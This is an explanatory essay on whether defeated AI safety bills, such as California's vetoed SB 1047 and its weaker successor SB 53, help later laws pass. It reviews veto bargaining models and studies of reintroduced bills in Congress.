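# Do failed AI safety bills make later passage more likely?

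## What counts as a failed bill, a successor and a weaker law

On September 29, 2024, Gavin Newsom, the governor of California, vetoed SB 1047, a bill that would have required companies training the most powerful AI models to guard against catastrophes. A year later he signed SB 53, a weaker bill on the same subject by the same state senator, Scott Wiener.

An AI safety bill is a proposed law that would make the developers of AI systems take steps against serious harm. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024), SB 1047 would have required developers to submit safety plans to the state attorney general, who could have held them liable for harm, and to keep the ability to turn their models off. Governors have vetoed ambitious bills of this kind and legislatures have let others stall, and sometimes a weaker law on the same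 subject has followed soon after. An advocate might be encouraged because the failed bill helped the later law pass, or worried because the weak law has taken the place of a strong one. To judge which reaction is right, we first need to define "failed", "came back" and "weaker", since people use each term to mean several different things.

### How a bill dies

A bill in the US Congress can fail at any of several stages, which the Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to the Legislative Process in the U.S. Congress* (2025) describes. A new bill normally goes to a committee, which receives far more bills than it can handle, and the chair picks the ones that get a hearing or a vote. A bill that the committee approves goes onto a calendar, a list of bills that the whole chamber may debate, but many are never taken up. In the House, the majority party's leaders largely decide which ones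 are. In the Senate, no rule lets a simple majority end debate on a bill, so opponents can filibuster by prolonging the debate or threatening to. Ending a filibuster usually takes the votes of 60 of the 100 senators, in a procedure called cloture. Both chambers must pass exactly the same text before the bill goes to the president, who may veto it. Congress can override a veto only with two-thirds of the votes in each chamber, and it rarely does.

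State bills follow roughly the same process, with a governor in place of the president. Most are never formally rejected. MultiState, a firm that tracks state legislation for businesses, says they usually peter out at some stage. The details vary considerably between states. In most, a bill that the governor neither signs nor vetoes becomes law, but eleven give the governor a "pocket veto", which lets the governor kill a bill by taking no action after the legislature adjourns.

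A failed bill is one that did not become law in the session in which a member introduced it, whatever stopped it. In Congress, a bill that has not become law by the end of the two-year Congress expires, and a member who still wants it must reintroduce it (Library of Congress, 2020). More than half of the states also work in two-year cycles and let unfinished bills carry over from the first year into the second. Hawaii began its 2024 session with 2,858 such bills (Wiens, 2024). California is stricter: under its constitution, a first-year bill must pass the chamber where it started by January 31 of the second year, or that chamber can do nothing more with it (Micheli, 2022). A bill stuck halfway through a two-year session has therefore stalled but not yet failed.

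That definition groups vetoed bills with bills that nobody ever voted on. A vetoed bill has already won a majority in both chambers, and in California the governor may attach objections when returning it, which can teach the sponsor something about what the governor might sign. A sponsor learns much less when a committee chair never schedules the bill. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models and could give the public a false sense of security. He also agreed with Wiener that the state could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, and promised to work with the legislature on a better approach. Juan Alanis, a California assemblyman who lost a bill on youth unemployment and homelessness to a veto the same year, told CalMatters (2024) that he would take the governor's cost objections into account and try again.

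Some bills that die in committee, though, are in effect vetoed without written reasons. CalMatters (2025) reported that the California Senate's Appropriations Committee decides in secret to kill hundreds of bills a year, often at the request of the governor's administration.

The votes a bill won before its veto should also be discounted somewhat. Newsom vetoed 189 bills in 2024, and by CalMatters' count, 170 of them had passed both chambers with more than two-thirds of the vote, enough for an override. But the California legislature last overrode a veto in 1979, so a veto there is close to final. One explanation, from the political scientist Thad Kousser, is that legislators are glad to let the governor kill bills they would rather not be seen voting against. If so, a lopsided vote for a bill that legislators expect to be vetoed is weaker evidence of support than it seems. In Kentucky, a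 bare majority can override, and legislators overrode almost every veto in 2026, by MultiState's tally, so a veto there is closer to a delay.

### What makes a later law a successor

A reintroduced bill is fairly easy to recognise because it returns in a later session in the same or nearly the same form. Successors are harder to recognise because legislators often move text from one bill into another. Volden and Wiseman (2024), in *Where Bills Die in the U.S. Senate*, looked for such transfers in the three Congresses that sat between 2017 and early 2023. Among senators' bills that got beyond the committee stage, the share whose language became law inside another measure, such as a budget package or the annual defence bill, rose from 7% to 18%, or from 36 bills to 102. A researcher who tracked those 102 bills by number would have counted them as failures.

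So a successor has to be identified by its content. It is a later bill on the same problem that takes over some of the failed bill's provisions, whatever its title and whoever sponsors it. Both conditions are necessary. Without the second, almost every failed bill would eventually have a successor, since legislatures return to most large subjects. In the month before he vetoed SB 1047, Newsom signed 17 other bills on generative AI, many of them about deepfakes, watermarks and the use of performers' likenesses. Even if one of the deepfake laws had come a year after the veto, it would not have been a successor to SB 1047, which was about catastrophic risk.

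### Three questions about the outcome

People who ask whether a failed bill "won in the end" usually mean one of three things: whether a later law passed at all, how strong that law was when signed, or how strong the rules were some years later. These questions can have different answers. Suppose one state passes a weak law soon after a defeat and then strengthens it every few years (ratcheting). Another passes the same weak law and never changes it, because the law itself has made stronger rules harder to pass (lock-in). A third passes nothing for ten years and then adopts a strong law. The first two states have succeeded and the third has failed if the test is whether a law passed quickly, but the third may have the strongest rules in the eleventh year.

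A simple way to compare the strength of a failed bill and a later law is to list the bill's main duties and mark each as kept, weakened, dropped or restored later. Suppose a governor vetoes a bill on the safety of private dams. Two years later the legislature passes a successor, and in the sixth year it amends that law.

| Duty in the failed bill | The law in year two | Mark at passage | Mark in year six |
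|---|---|---|---|
| File an emergency plan with the state | Same duty | Kept | Kept |
| Pay an outside engineer to inspect the dam every year | The owner's own staff inspect every three years | Weakened | Weakened |
| Report leaks within 24 hours | Report leaks within 15 days | Weakened | Restored later |
| Be able to drain the reservoir in ten days | No such duty | Dropped | Dropped |
| Pay for all damage downstream | No such duty | Dropped | Dropped |

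When it passes, the law keeps one of the five duties, weakens two and drops two. Four years of ratcheting bring back one. Describing this as heavy dilution with a modest recovery is more useful than saying "the bill came back and passed".

The measure counts every duty equally, though the duty to pay for damage might help the people downstream more than the other four combined. A law can also repeat a duty word for word but apply it to far fewer dams, so the list has to include who is covered and what the penalties are wherever those change. Successors sometimes add duties that the failed bill lacked, and these need their own lines. Sponsors often soften a bill on its way through the legislature, so a successor that looks weak compared with the bill as introduced may look reasonably strong compared with the version the governor vetoed. The last version before defeat is the fairer baseline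 for judging what was lost in the defeat. Dilution is relative to the failed bill, and even the diluted dam law is much stronger than the status quo in this example, where no dam law existed before.

### The missing comparison

Even when a successor has passed and its strength is clear, the sequence alone proves very little about whether the earlier defeat contributed. To know what the defeat contributed, researchers would have to compare what happened with what would have happened in the same state, at the same time and under the same governor, if nobody had tried the first bill. To know whether asking for too much was a mistake, they would also need to know what would have happened if the sponsor had started with the weak bill. Neither alternative can be observed, so every method for studying the question is an attempt to find a reasonable substitute.

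The obvious stand-in is to compare bills that have failed before with bills that are new. This runs into selection, because sponsors do not retry their failures at random. *Bill Reintroduction in the U.S. House* traced reused text from 2003 to 2023, and *Bill Reintroduction in the U.S. House* (2025) reports that members were likelier to bring back bills with more cosponsors, the colleagues who formally sign on in support. Some invented numbers show how badly this can mislead. Say that 100 bills fail, 30 with wide support and 70 with narrow support. In any session a bill with wide support has a 40% chance of passing and one with narrow support has a 5% chance, whatever happened to it before. Sponsors bring back only the 30. Twelve of them pass, a success rate of 40%, while new bills with the same mix of support pass at a rate of 15.5%. The retried bills do more than twice as well, and defeat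 has done nothing for any of them. (The bias can run the other way too. The easiest bills pass at the first attempt, so the failures are harder material to begin with.)

Case histories have the same problem, but worse. *Bill Sponsorship and Congressional Support for Policy Proposals* argues that research on Congress has relied on biased samples and overlooked the many bills that are neither famous nor close to enactment. People write about a defeated bill when a later bill follows it, as happened with SB 1047.

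Another problem is that a single cause may explain two events that look as if one led to the other. If one of the invented dams bursts, the sponsor will bring the bill back and the governor will sign it, both because of the flood. An election that brings in a friendlier majority can have the same effect. The cause can also predate the first bill's defeat. On the day of the SB 1047 veto, *Governor Newsom announces new initiatives to advance safe and responsible AI* (Office of the Governor of California, 2024) named a group of experts to help develop "workable guardrails" and said that the governor would keep working with the legislature on the matter in its next session. A governor who wanted a milder law on frontier AI would veto the first bill and sign the second, and his preferences would explain both decisions even if the defeat had no effect.

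On the other hand, Newsom might never have called in the experts if SB 1047 had not reached his desk, and he wrote that the bill had "magnified the conversation about threats" from AI. This is evidence that trying to pass the bill was useful, but it doesn't show whether the defeat also helped. Accounts of failed bills tend to credit the loss with everything the campaign achieved.

When a vote is very close, the result depends largely on chance, so narrow losers and narrow winners should be similar in other respects. *The aftermath of ballot box success and failure* (Gill, Lang and Pearson-Merkowitz, 2023) compares such towns in American referendums on funding to preserve open land. Towns where the first referendum barely failed went on to hold about 0.5 more referendums than towns where it barely passed, and to pass about 0.28 more. Second attempts succeeded about half the time. This is good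 evidence that a narrow defeat is often reversible, but weaker evidence that defeat helps. Towns that won already had the money and had less reason to ask again, so they would have passed fewer later referendums even if losing had no effect.

### Four hypotheses

On the optimistic view, a failed bill helps later ones pass. A veto can reveal what the governor would accept, sponsors can reuse the draft, and the fight may have brought together allies who did not know one another. *Rewarding Dysfunction* examines 270 "dead on arrival" bills that majority parties in Congress brought to the floor from 2003 through 2012, and argues that interest groups reward this because such bills push friendly lawmakers to unite behind the group's preferred version. But uniting a party behind a bill does not guarantee that it will pass. If defeat helps, places where a bill failed should pass laws sooner, or pass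 stronger ones, than similar places where nobody had tried.

A bill's failure may have no effect on whether a similar law passes later. The law may pass only when a favorable majority or governor takes office or a disaster occurs, and the earlier bill may show only that some people already wanted it. If so, the dates of passage should follow elections and scandals, and states where a bill failed should pass laws no faster than comparable states without a failed bill.

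Defeat might also make later passage less likely. Supporters have used up money and goodwill, opponents have learned how to organise, and legislators may not want to go through it all again. Gill and colleagues suggest that narrow losers might be discouraged and either give up or take their cause elsewhere. Susan Bonilla, whose pharmacists' association had spent years on a drug-pricing bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024, told CalMatters that repeating the process would be a poor use of legislators' time. The extreme case is breakdown, in which bargaining ends and no successor ever passes.

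The last hypothesis is that defeat leads to a weak law that locks in low ambition, because legislators consider the problem dealt with, companies build their business around the weak rules and defend them, and public attention moves on. This hypothesis concerns the rules years later, so it can be true even if defeat also helps a law to pass. If both are true, an advocate who accepts a weak successor would help pass a law now but make it harder to get a stronger one later. Lock-in also takes the longest of the four hypotheses to test. By December 2026, little more than a year had passed since SB 53 was signed, which is little time for a law to become entrenched or be strengthened.

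## Bargaining theory and what happened to vetoed bills

A defeat might help later bills because a veto shows the legislature what the governor will not sign. Political scientists have modelled vetoes as bargaining since the late 1970s. We can use their models to work out when this information is worth having, what the legislature gives up to get it, and whether the defeat contributed to the later law.

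### Who has to agree

In *Veto Players* (2002), the political scientist George Tsebelis argued that a government's ability to change its laws depends on how many people or bodies have to agree and how far apart their preferences are. He called these people and bodies veto players. A bill can pass only if every veto player prefers it to the status quo, so adding a veto player can shrink the set of bills that can pass or leave it unchanged, but can't enlarge it.

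Imagine that every possible law on a subject has a place on a line. The status quo, with no law, is at 0, and the law that the majority in the legislature wants is at 10. The governor and the legislature each dislike a law in proportion to its distance from their favourite point. A governor whose favourite is 3 will accept anything from 0 to 6, because 6 is exactly as far from 3 as 0 is. The legislature would take anything above 0, so both would accept any law between 0 and 6.

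If a committee chair whose favourite is 2 can also block the bill, nothing above 4 can pass, because the chair would rather keep the present rules. A chair who wants looser rules than the present ones, at −1 for example, would block every bill above 0. A chair at 5 would make no difference, because that chair would accept every bill the governor accepts. On this line, the number of veto players matters less than the position of the most reluctant one.

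Tsebelis's theory identifies the laws that could pass, but it doesn't predict which of them the legislature will propose, or what happens if the legislature misjudges what the governor will sign.

### Take it or leave it

In 1978, Thomas Romer and Howard Rosenthal published a model of how one side chooses a proposal that the other can accept or refuse but cannot change. If the proposal fails, the status quo stays. *Models of Vetoes and Veto Bargaining* (Cameron and McCarty 2004) reviews the models that grew out of this one. In the version for vetoes, the legislature passes a bill, the president or governor signs or vetoes it, and after a veto the legislature votes on whether to override.

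When the legislature knows exactly what the governor wants, we can solve the game by working backwards from the governor's decision. The governor at 3 will sign anything up to 6, so the legislature passes 6, the best bill it can get. (At exactly 6, the governor is indifferent between the bill and no law. We assume the governor signs, but a careful legislature would aim slightly lower.) The legislature gets the whole gain and leaves the governor no better off than with no law, because it writes the bill and the governor can only sign or veto it.

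Overrides can push the result further. If 4 is the favourite of the legislator whose vote would complete a two-thirds majority, the legislature can pass 8 whatever the governor thinks. But overrides are rare. McCarty and Poole count 104 among the 1,448 regular vetoes presidents cast from 1789 through 1992, or 7%. The rest of the example leaves overrides out.

A legislature that knows the governor's wishes never passes a bill that the governor will veto, yet the veto power still moves the law from 10 to 6. Counting vetoes is therefore a poor way to measure a governor's influence. Cameron and McCarty describe a proof by the political scientist David Primo that such a legislature makes the same offer however many chances it has to try again. When both sides have full knowledge, no bills fail, so there are no successors to failed bills. A veto can help by giving information only if the legislature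 was unsure about something beforehand.

### When the legislature is unsure of the governor

The political scientist Charles Cameron built a model around that uncertainty. *Explaining the Patterns*, a chapter of his book *Veto Bargaining* (Cameron 2000), lists the three facts the model had to explain: vetoes happen, several vetoes in a row on the same subject are relatively common, and Congress often makes concessions along the way. In the process he called sequential veto bargaining, Congress has a rough idea of what the president might accept and passes a tough bill that has a reasonable chance. If the president vetoes it, Congress concludes that it is probably facing a tough president and passes a milder bill. After each veto there is some chance that bargaining breaks down and the bill never comes back, for instance because a sponsor loses an election or the leadership refuses to give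 the subject more time.

Suppose, on the same line, that the legislature doesn't know whether the governor is tough, with a favourite of 3, or accommodating, with a favourite of 9. The tough governor signs bills up to 6. The accommodating one would sign a bill at 10, since it is only one step from their favourite. The legislature thinks there is a 0.3 chance that the governor is accommodating. After a veto, bargaining breaks down with probability b.

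If the legislature passes 6, either governor signs it and the result is a certain 6. If it passes 10, it gets 10 three times in ten. Seven times in ten it gets a veto, after which it can pass 6, provided that bargaining has not broken down. If it has, the result is 0. The average result of passing 10 first is therefore

0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × 6 × (1 − b) = 3 + 4.2(1 − b).

This beats a certain 6 only if b is below about 0.29. How much risk the legislature should take depends heavily on how likely it is that the governor is friendly:

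| Chance that the governor is accommodating | Passing 10 first pays if the chance of breakdown is below |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.07 |
| 0.3 | 0.29 |
| 0.5 | 0.67 |
| More than 0.6 | It always pays |

Suppose the legislature passes a bill of strength 10, the governor vetoes it, and a year later the governor signs one of strength 6. The tough governor would have signed the weaker bill in the first year, so the veto delayed the law by a year and put it at risk without making it stronger. A weak successor is therefore not evidence that the defeat helped, though it may easily look that way to an outsider, because we would see the same sequence if the defeat hadn't helped.

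In this example, an ambitious first bill can be a good bet even though its defeat is a pure loss. If the chance of breakdown is 0.2, passing 10 first is worth 6.36 on average, slightly more than the safe 6. All of the gain comes from the cases in which the governor signs 10. After a veto, the legislature can expect only 4.8, because there is a one in five chance that it will end up with nothing. A veto in this model is always bad news for the legislature, because it rules out the friendly governor and never gives a reason to ask for more. That information is useful only to a legislature that would otherwise have kept passing 10.

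### Bluffs and threats

So far the accommodating governor, at 9, has had no reason to bluff, because 10 is closer to 9 than 6 is. A governor at 7 would also sign 10 if the alternative were no law, but would much prefer 6, which is only one step away. Signing 10 gives this governor a loss of 3. Vetoing it gives a loss of 1 if the milder bill follows and 7 if bargaining breaks down, which averages 1 + 6b, where b is the chance of breakdown. If b is below one third, the governor will therefore veto 10 despite preferring it to no law, and the legislature will learn nothing from the veto because both kinds of governor would veto. The legislature would do better to open with 8, which a governor at 7 likes as much as 6 and would sign rather than risk a breakdown.

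Cameron and McCarty work through a similar case. On the scale used here, their two governors prefer policies at 2.5 and 6, and the friendlier one signs the tough bill only if the chance of breakdown is at least 0.6. A high risk of breakdown makes the legislature more cautious about opening with a strong bill, but also makes the governor more cautious about holding out. An advocate who sees a veto followed by a weaker law cannot easily tell whether the governor would never have signed the strong one.

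A governor may also veto one bill to influence others. In Nolan McCarty's model, described in the same review, a president who faces a series of bills has a reason to look tough early, when many bills are still to come. Congress knows this, so it offers milder bills early in the term and tougher ones later. If governors think the same way, a veto of one technology bill could weaken later bills on different problems, none of which would count as a successor to the vetoed bill.

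A legislature can also sometimes learn what a governor wants by asking, without losing a bill to a veto. In a model of veto threats by Steven Matthews, the president makes a speech before Congress writes the bill. The president can say anything without penalty, but the speech still reveals some of what the president wants. In the example with governors at 3 and 9, the governor at 9 gains by promising to sign 10, and the tough governor, at 3, threatens a veto. The legislature therefore passes the right bill the first time. This fails with a governor at 7 instead of 9, because that governor would make the same threat as the tough one.

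Veto threats seem to matter a lot. In *Introduction to the American Political Process*, lecture slides that summarise Cameron's findings, Magazinnik reports that presidents threatened to veto 34% of important bills when the other party controlled Congress. The threats usually brought concessions, and the concessions usually prevented a veto. A bill that is never vetoed can therefore be weakened as much as one that is. This is another reason not to attribute all of the dilution in a successor bill to the veto.

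The models leave out some things that matter to people who write bills, including that bills have many parts. A bill might combine safety plans, outside audits and legal liability, and a governor might object strongly to one and not mind the others. If its successor dropped the liability and strengthened the audits, it would be hard to place on a single line. Cameron and McCarty say it is an open question how different bargaining would look with several dimensions. The legislature would also learn less from an unexplained veto, because it would not know which part had caused it, though written objections from the governor would help.

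The model also leaves out resentment. Economists have run many laboratory experiments on a game in which one person proposes how to split a sum of money, and neither gets anything if the other refuses. According to Cameron and McCarty's summary, people sometimes reject stingy offers even when they would be better off accepting. The game differs from a veto in several ways, and Cameron and McCarty knew of little or no experimental work on vetoes themselves. Still, a governor who felt pressured might become harder to bargain with than the model assumes, and a sponsor who asks for the most the governor seems likely to accept may get a veto.

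### What can change between the two bills

In the worked example, the governor signs 6 after the veto because nothing else has changed. In reality, a year or more may pass, and two kinds of change could make the later law stronger.

The simplest reason a bill might pass after a veto is a new veto player. If an election replaces the governor at 3 with one at 5, the legislature can pass a bill at 10, and the earlier veto contributed only if it affected the election. A new committee chair can have the same effect. Turnover can also make passage harder, since a legislature that waits for a better governor may get a worse one.

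The status quo can also get worse while the law stays the same. Private dams age, for example, so leaving them unregulated becomes more dangerous every year. Suppose the outcome of having no law falls from 0 to −2. The tough governor at 3 is now five steps from the status quo instead of three and will accept anything up to 8. If the governor vetoes a bill at 10 in the first year and signs one at 8 in the second, the legislature gets a stronger law than the governor would have signed at first. The governor would have signed the second bill even if nobody had tried before, although the earlier campaign might look responsible for it.

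A defeat does help in one way here. If the legislature had passed 6 in the first year, that law would have become the new status quo. The rules would already have been stricter than the governor's ideal of 3, so the governor would have vetoed anything stricter still, even after conditions got worse. A legislature that lost in the first year could get 8 in the second, while one that won could get no more than 6. This lock-in depends on conditions getting worse and on the same governor staying in office. The public also has no law in the meantime, so the effect matters for timing a bill but hardly justifies wanting a veto.

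### What happened to 434 vetoed bills

Cameron tested his model on 434 presidential vetoes from 1945 to 1992. *The Presidential Veto*, his later essay, reports that presidents vetoed only about 2% of the bills Congress passed. The rate was as high as 20% for very important bills when the president and the majority in Congress belonged to different parties.

The fate of a vetoed bill depended mainly on how important it was. Congress revised vetoed bills and passed them again many times, but Cameron found that it generally did so only for the most consequential ones. Less important bills were usually abandoned after a veto. He suggests this is because time for floor debate is scarce, and a minor bill that has already used some is unlikely to get more.

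Minor and major bills can fare so differently after a veto that an average over all vetoes would be a poor guide to the prospects of either. In June 1947 President Truman vetoed a bill for the relief of one child's legal guardian, and nobody in Congress challenged the veto. The same month he vetoed the Taft-Hartley Act, one of the most important labour laws of the century, and both chambers overrode him within three days.

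In the model's terms, important bills have a low chance of breakdown. Cameron and McCarty attribute this to the bills' powerful advocates, who can keep a bill on the agenda after a setback. The model implies that a legislature that expects another chance can open with a tougher bill and concede less after a veto, and so may well get a second veto.

When Congress passed a vetoed bill again, it usually gave something up. Cameron read the legislative histories and often found concessions in the successor bills, although the record was sometimes ambiguous. *Testing the Models* (Cameron 2000), another chapter of the book, checks this by combining votes on the original bills and their successors with estimates of each legislator's general position.

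The method assumes that legislators vote for a bill if they are closer to it than to the status quo. With the status quo at 0 and a bill at 10, everyone above 5 votes yes. If the next bill is at 6, everyone above 3 votes yes. The dividing line moves towards the president and the majority grows, so a researcher can estimate the size of the concession from the votes. These estimates confirmed that concessions were important to the process. They could be wrong, though, if legislators changed their votes for other reasons, such as a favour or a shift in public opinion.

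Wikisum's *Cameron*, a set of anonymous student notes on the book, reports that 80% of repassed bills included some kind of concession. The person who archived the notes does not vouch for their accuracy, so the figure is best read as "most". It is separate from the 80% in Cameron's essay, which is the share of regular vetoes that Congress tried to override when the bill was consequential and the other party held the presidency. About 45% of all override attempts succeeded.

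Supporters who bring back a vetoed bill unchanged may still be serious about passing it, because they may be seeking an override. If Congress is trying to win over the last few legislators for a two-thirds majority, and isn't sure who they will be when the vote is held, it may sensibly pass the same bill again in the hope of getting enough votes. Cameron's model of overrides produces repeated vetoes without concessions.

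Cameron's findings are good evidence that presidents use vetoes to get weaker bills and that major bills often survive a veto. They are much weaker evidence that defeat helps a bill pass later. In the worked example, every bill that Congress passes after a veto contains a concession, but the defeats do not make passage more likely. The tendency of important bills to come back may also be a selection effect, since they had powerful advocates from the start.

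### Bills that Congress expected to lose

All of this assumes that the legislature wanted its first bill to become law. In 2001, Tim Groseclose and Nolan McCarty proposed a model in which the legislature may not want that. In their model, Congress knows the president's views, but voters are unsure whether the president is a moderate or an extremist. If the president is extreme, Congress can show this to voters through what they called a blame-game veto, by passing a popular bill that the president is certain to reject.

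This tactic makes sense only if voters are unsure about the president and Congress cares more about the next election than about the policy. It should be more common in election years, and it should hurt the president. Groseclose and McCarty found that presidents' approval ratings did fall after major vetoes.

A blame game requires a veto that Congress can predict, whereas in Cameron's model Congress hopes the president will sign. Gilmour used this difference to test the two accounts in *Sequential Veto Bargaining and Blame Game Politics as Explanations of Presidential Vetoes*. For every vetoed bill from six Congresses between 1987 and 2000 in which the president's opponents held the majority, he read the coverage in the main newspapers and *Congressional Quarterly* at the time of final passage. He classed a veto as sure if a reporter or a reliable observer called it certain or expected and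 there was no sign that the president was wavering.

After setting aside 23 minor bills, Gilmour had 78 vetoes:

| What the press reported at final passage | Vetoes |
|---|---|
| Veto sure or expected | 30 |
| President had threatened or promised a veto | 17 |
| Some doubt about what the president would do | 13 |
| Veto came as a surprise | 3 |
| Bill had two-thirds support in both chambers, but Congress did not override | 9 |
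| Congress overrode the veto | 6 |

In about 60% of cases, Congress passed a bill that had no reasonable chance of becoming law. Gilmour also checked whether a veto threat at the time of passage might have been a bluff by looking at 86 fairly important and controversial bills that became law in the same Congresses. Reporters had not described any of them as a sure veto, and only one had faced a veto threat when it passed. The Congressional Research Service's *Veto Threats and Vetoes in the George W. Bush and Obama Administrations* (2020) found that presidents were more likely to veto a bill after a direct threat than after a statement that their advisers would recommend a veto, so members of Congress can learn a good deal about the likelihood of a veto from the wording before they vote.

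Gilmour's results are strong evidence that Congress could foresee most of these vetoes, but they don't show that it staged all the ones it could foresee. He counted 28 of the 78 as likely blame games because they dealt with issues, such as the minimum wage, family leave or tax cuts, on which a veto would be unpopular with a large group of voters. Congress could foresee another 19 but probably did not want them. Several of those were vetoes of spending bills from 1995 and 1996, when a new Republican majority seems to have overestimated how much it could force on President Clinton. Gilmour also did all the classifying himself, and his test captures only what people believed at the end. Congress may have been unsure whether the president would veto a bill when it began writing it, and learned from his threats along the way.

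He then looked at the cases that should fit Cameron's theory best, those in which a president vetoed two bills on very similar subjects. He found twelve from the Eisenhower to the Clinton administrations. Both vetoes were easy to predict in seven cases, four cases involved some uncertainty, and in the remaining one the president had earlier supported the first bill. Housing policy in 1959 is a good example of real bargaining. Eisenhower's officials never clearly threatened a veto, Congress scaled the bill back after each of two vetoes, and the third version passed.

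But a concession after a veto does not prove that Congress was bargaining in earnest. Gilmour points out that the majority might provoke a veto or two to make a point, offer small concessions to look reasonable, and finally pass a compromise so that voters do not accuse it of doing nothing. That compromise would look just like one reached through the sequential bargaining Cameron describes. Cameron uses welfare reform under Clinton as a leading case of such bargaining, while Gilmour lists it among the likely blame games because the press described the bill as destined for a veto. Both could be partly right, since the Republicans may have wanted a campaign issue at first and only later wanted the bill to become law.

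Cameron found few blame-game vetoes, partly because he defined them more narrowly than Gilmour did. He counted a veto only if it was prominent, came shortly before a presidential election and led to a hopeless override attempt. Gilmour did not restrict the timing, and he studied a later, more partisan period.

By 2020 Cameron had moved some way towards the other side. Cameron and Gibson (2020), in *New Directions in Veto Bargaining*, argue that the bargaining models still predict which policies pass, but no longer explain much of what Congress does along the way. Only 31% of override attempts succeeded between 1975 and 2018. Of the 62 that failed, 34 fell short by at least a tenth of the votes required, which is odd if their supporters were trying to win. In the most striking case, House Republicans voted 54 times in their first four years in control of the chamber to repeal all or part of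 the Affordable Care Act, President Obama's health insurance law, although none of these bills could become law.

Cameron and Gibson suggest that the legislators who kept passing doomed bills were addressing their own most committed supporters. These supporters want representatives who will work hard when there is a real chance to change the law, but they can't easily tell which ones will. Passing a doomed bill repeatedly takes effort that a lazy legislator wouldn't make, so it works as proof of commitment, which Cameron and Gibson call virtue signalling. A blame game doesn't explain the repetition well, because voters hardly need to see the same veto or blocked bill dozens of times.

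Cameron and Gibson also suggest that legislators who spend their time on symbolic votes may have no usable bill when they get a chance to pass one. By contrast, Senator Bill Bradley spent years developing a tax reform before it had any chance of passing, and Representative Henry Waxman did the same with health bills, so both had careful drafts ready when the chance came. Cameron and Gibson think this may partly explain why the repeal of the health law failed even after Republicans had won the presidency, although they admit the idea is speculative. If they are right, whether a failed bill helps a later one depends partly on whether its drafters meant it to be put into practice.

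### What to expect of the successor

The three accounts lead to different expectations about what follows a veto.

| | Bargaining under uncertainty | Blame game | Virtue signalling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did the legislature expect the veto? | It was unsure | Yes | Yes |
| Next bill under the same president or governor | Milder, with a wider majority | Much the same, perhaps with small concessions, and a compromise once the issue has served its purpose | Almost identical, possibly many times |
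| After a friendlier president or governor takes office | A stronger bill can pass | The original idea can pass quickly | Serious lawmaking begins, but perhaps without a good draft |

The American family leave law, which guarantees only unpaid leave, is a good example of the blame game. President George H. W. Bush threatened to veto a family leave bill in the 101st Congress and then did. Democrats passed another shortly before the 1992 election, knowing that he would veto it and that they could not override him. They campaigned on the issue, won the presidency and passed the law in 1993. They did not need to make concessions to Bush because he could no longer veto the bill.

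This suggests that defeat could help in a way Cameron's model leaves out. A veto that loses the president votes may help replace the person who was blocking the bill. But a single veto is a small part of a presidential campaign, and a Democratic president would probably have signed a family leave law in 1993 even if Bush had not vetoed one. This route would also require an issue that many voters care about.

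Nearly all of this evidence is about presidents. Cameron and McCarty noted in 2004 that researchers had concentrated on the national government since the Second World War, and recommended studying the 50 states, whose veto rules differ. They also report that Eric Magar found support in several Latin American countries, especially Argentina and Uruguay, for a model related to the blame game, in which politicians use vetoes and doomed bills as publicity stunts. There is little evidence for either account among American governors, so we have to rely mostly on analogy.

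The analogy is weakest where one party controls both the legislature and the governor's office, because legislators then have little to gain from making the governor look extreme. One party controlled both in California when Newsom vetoed SB 1047, so a blame game is an unlikely explanation of that bill. Bargaining under uncertainty fits better, but Kousser's suggestion that legislators are happy to let the governor kill bills they dislike could also explain it. Such legislators would pass a strong bill without caring much whether it became law, and they would learn little they wanted to know from a veto.

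## Studies that follow reintroduced bills

Most failed bills, unlike vetoed ones, die in committee without a vote. *Machine learning improves our understanding of how laws are made*, a LegBranch article by three political scientists, reports that a typical two-year Congress enacts about 300 of 10,000 bills, or 3%. The rate has since fallen. LegiScan's *US Congress Legislature* lists 19,315 measures from 2023 and 2024, of which 275, or 1.4%, completed the process. Because so few bills pass, most reintroduced bills will fail whatever effect the first defeat had, so it is more useful to compare their failure rate with that of new bills.

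### House bills from 1979 to 2015

In her doctoral dissertation, *The Legislative Recycling Bin*, González-Aller (2018) made this comparison for public bills in the US House of Representatives over 18 Congresses. She counted a bill as a repeat if the same member had already introduced one with the same general topic and the same title, ignoring punctuation, capitalization and years. She began in 1979 because the House had until then capped cosponsors at 25 per bill. Members left out by the cap often showed support by introducing a copy of the bill, and those copies would have looked like retries.

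She then used logistic regression, which estimates how the odds of an outcome change with one factor while the others stay fixed. (The odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure.) The other factors included the sponsor's party, seniority and committee posts, the number of cosponsors, and whether the bill was major or trivial.

| Outcome | Bills compared | Coefficient for each further introduction | Change in the odds |
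|---|---|---|---|
| Committee sends the bill to the full House | 105,636 | −0.12 | −11% |
| House passes the bill | 105,636 | −0.17 | −16% |
| Bill becomes law, if the House has passed it | 10,378 | −0.16 | −15% |
| Bill becomes law, out of all bills | 105,636 | −0.24 | −21% |

All four results are statistically significant at the 1% level, but they aren't large. If a bill has a 4% chance of becoming law when a member first introduces it, a 21% fall in the odds with each reintroduction lowers that chance to 3.2% the second time and 2.5% the third. In the same model, bills sponsored by a member of the majority party had odds about two thirds higher than other bills. Bills prominent enough to appear in the *Congressional Quarterly Almanac*, a yearly record of Congress, had about twelve times the odds of other bills.

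The model assumes that the odds fall by the same proportion with every attempt. González-Aller suggests that a bill that fails on its first attempt may instead need a certain number of further attempts before it advances.

Experience doesn't seem to help members pass reintroduced bills. After about five years in the House, members passed a growing share of their new bills, but not of their reintroduced ones. Even so, by a member's tenth year, about 27% of the bills they introduced were repeats.

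### Why repeats do worse

Reintroduced bills would do worse than new ones even if failure had no effect on a bill's chances, because many of the bills that were easy to pass have already passed. Suppose members introduce 1,000 new bills. A hundred of them have a 40% chance of passing in any Congress, the other 900 have a 1% chance, and these chances never change. In the first Congress, 40 strong bills and 9 weak ones pass, a rate of 4.9%. Members reintroduce all 951 failures in the next Congress, and 24 strong bills and about 9 weak ones pass, a rate of 3.5%. The odds of passing are about 30% lower than in the first Congress, a bigger fall than any González-Aller found.

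Her controls partly address this problem, but most of them describe the sponsor. Two bills from the same senior member of the majority party may face very different opposition, and the one with more opponents is more likely to be reintroduced two years later.

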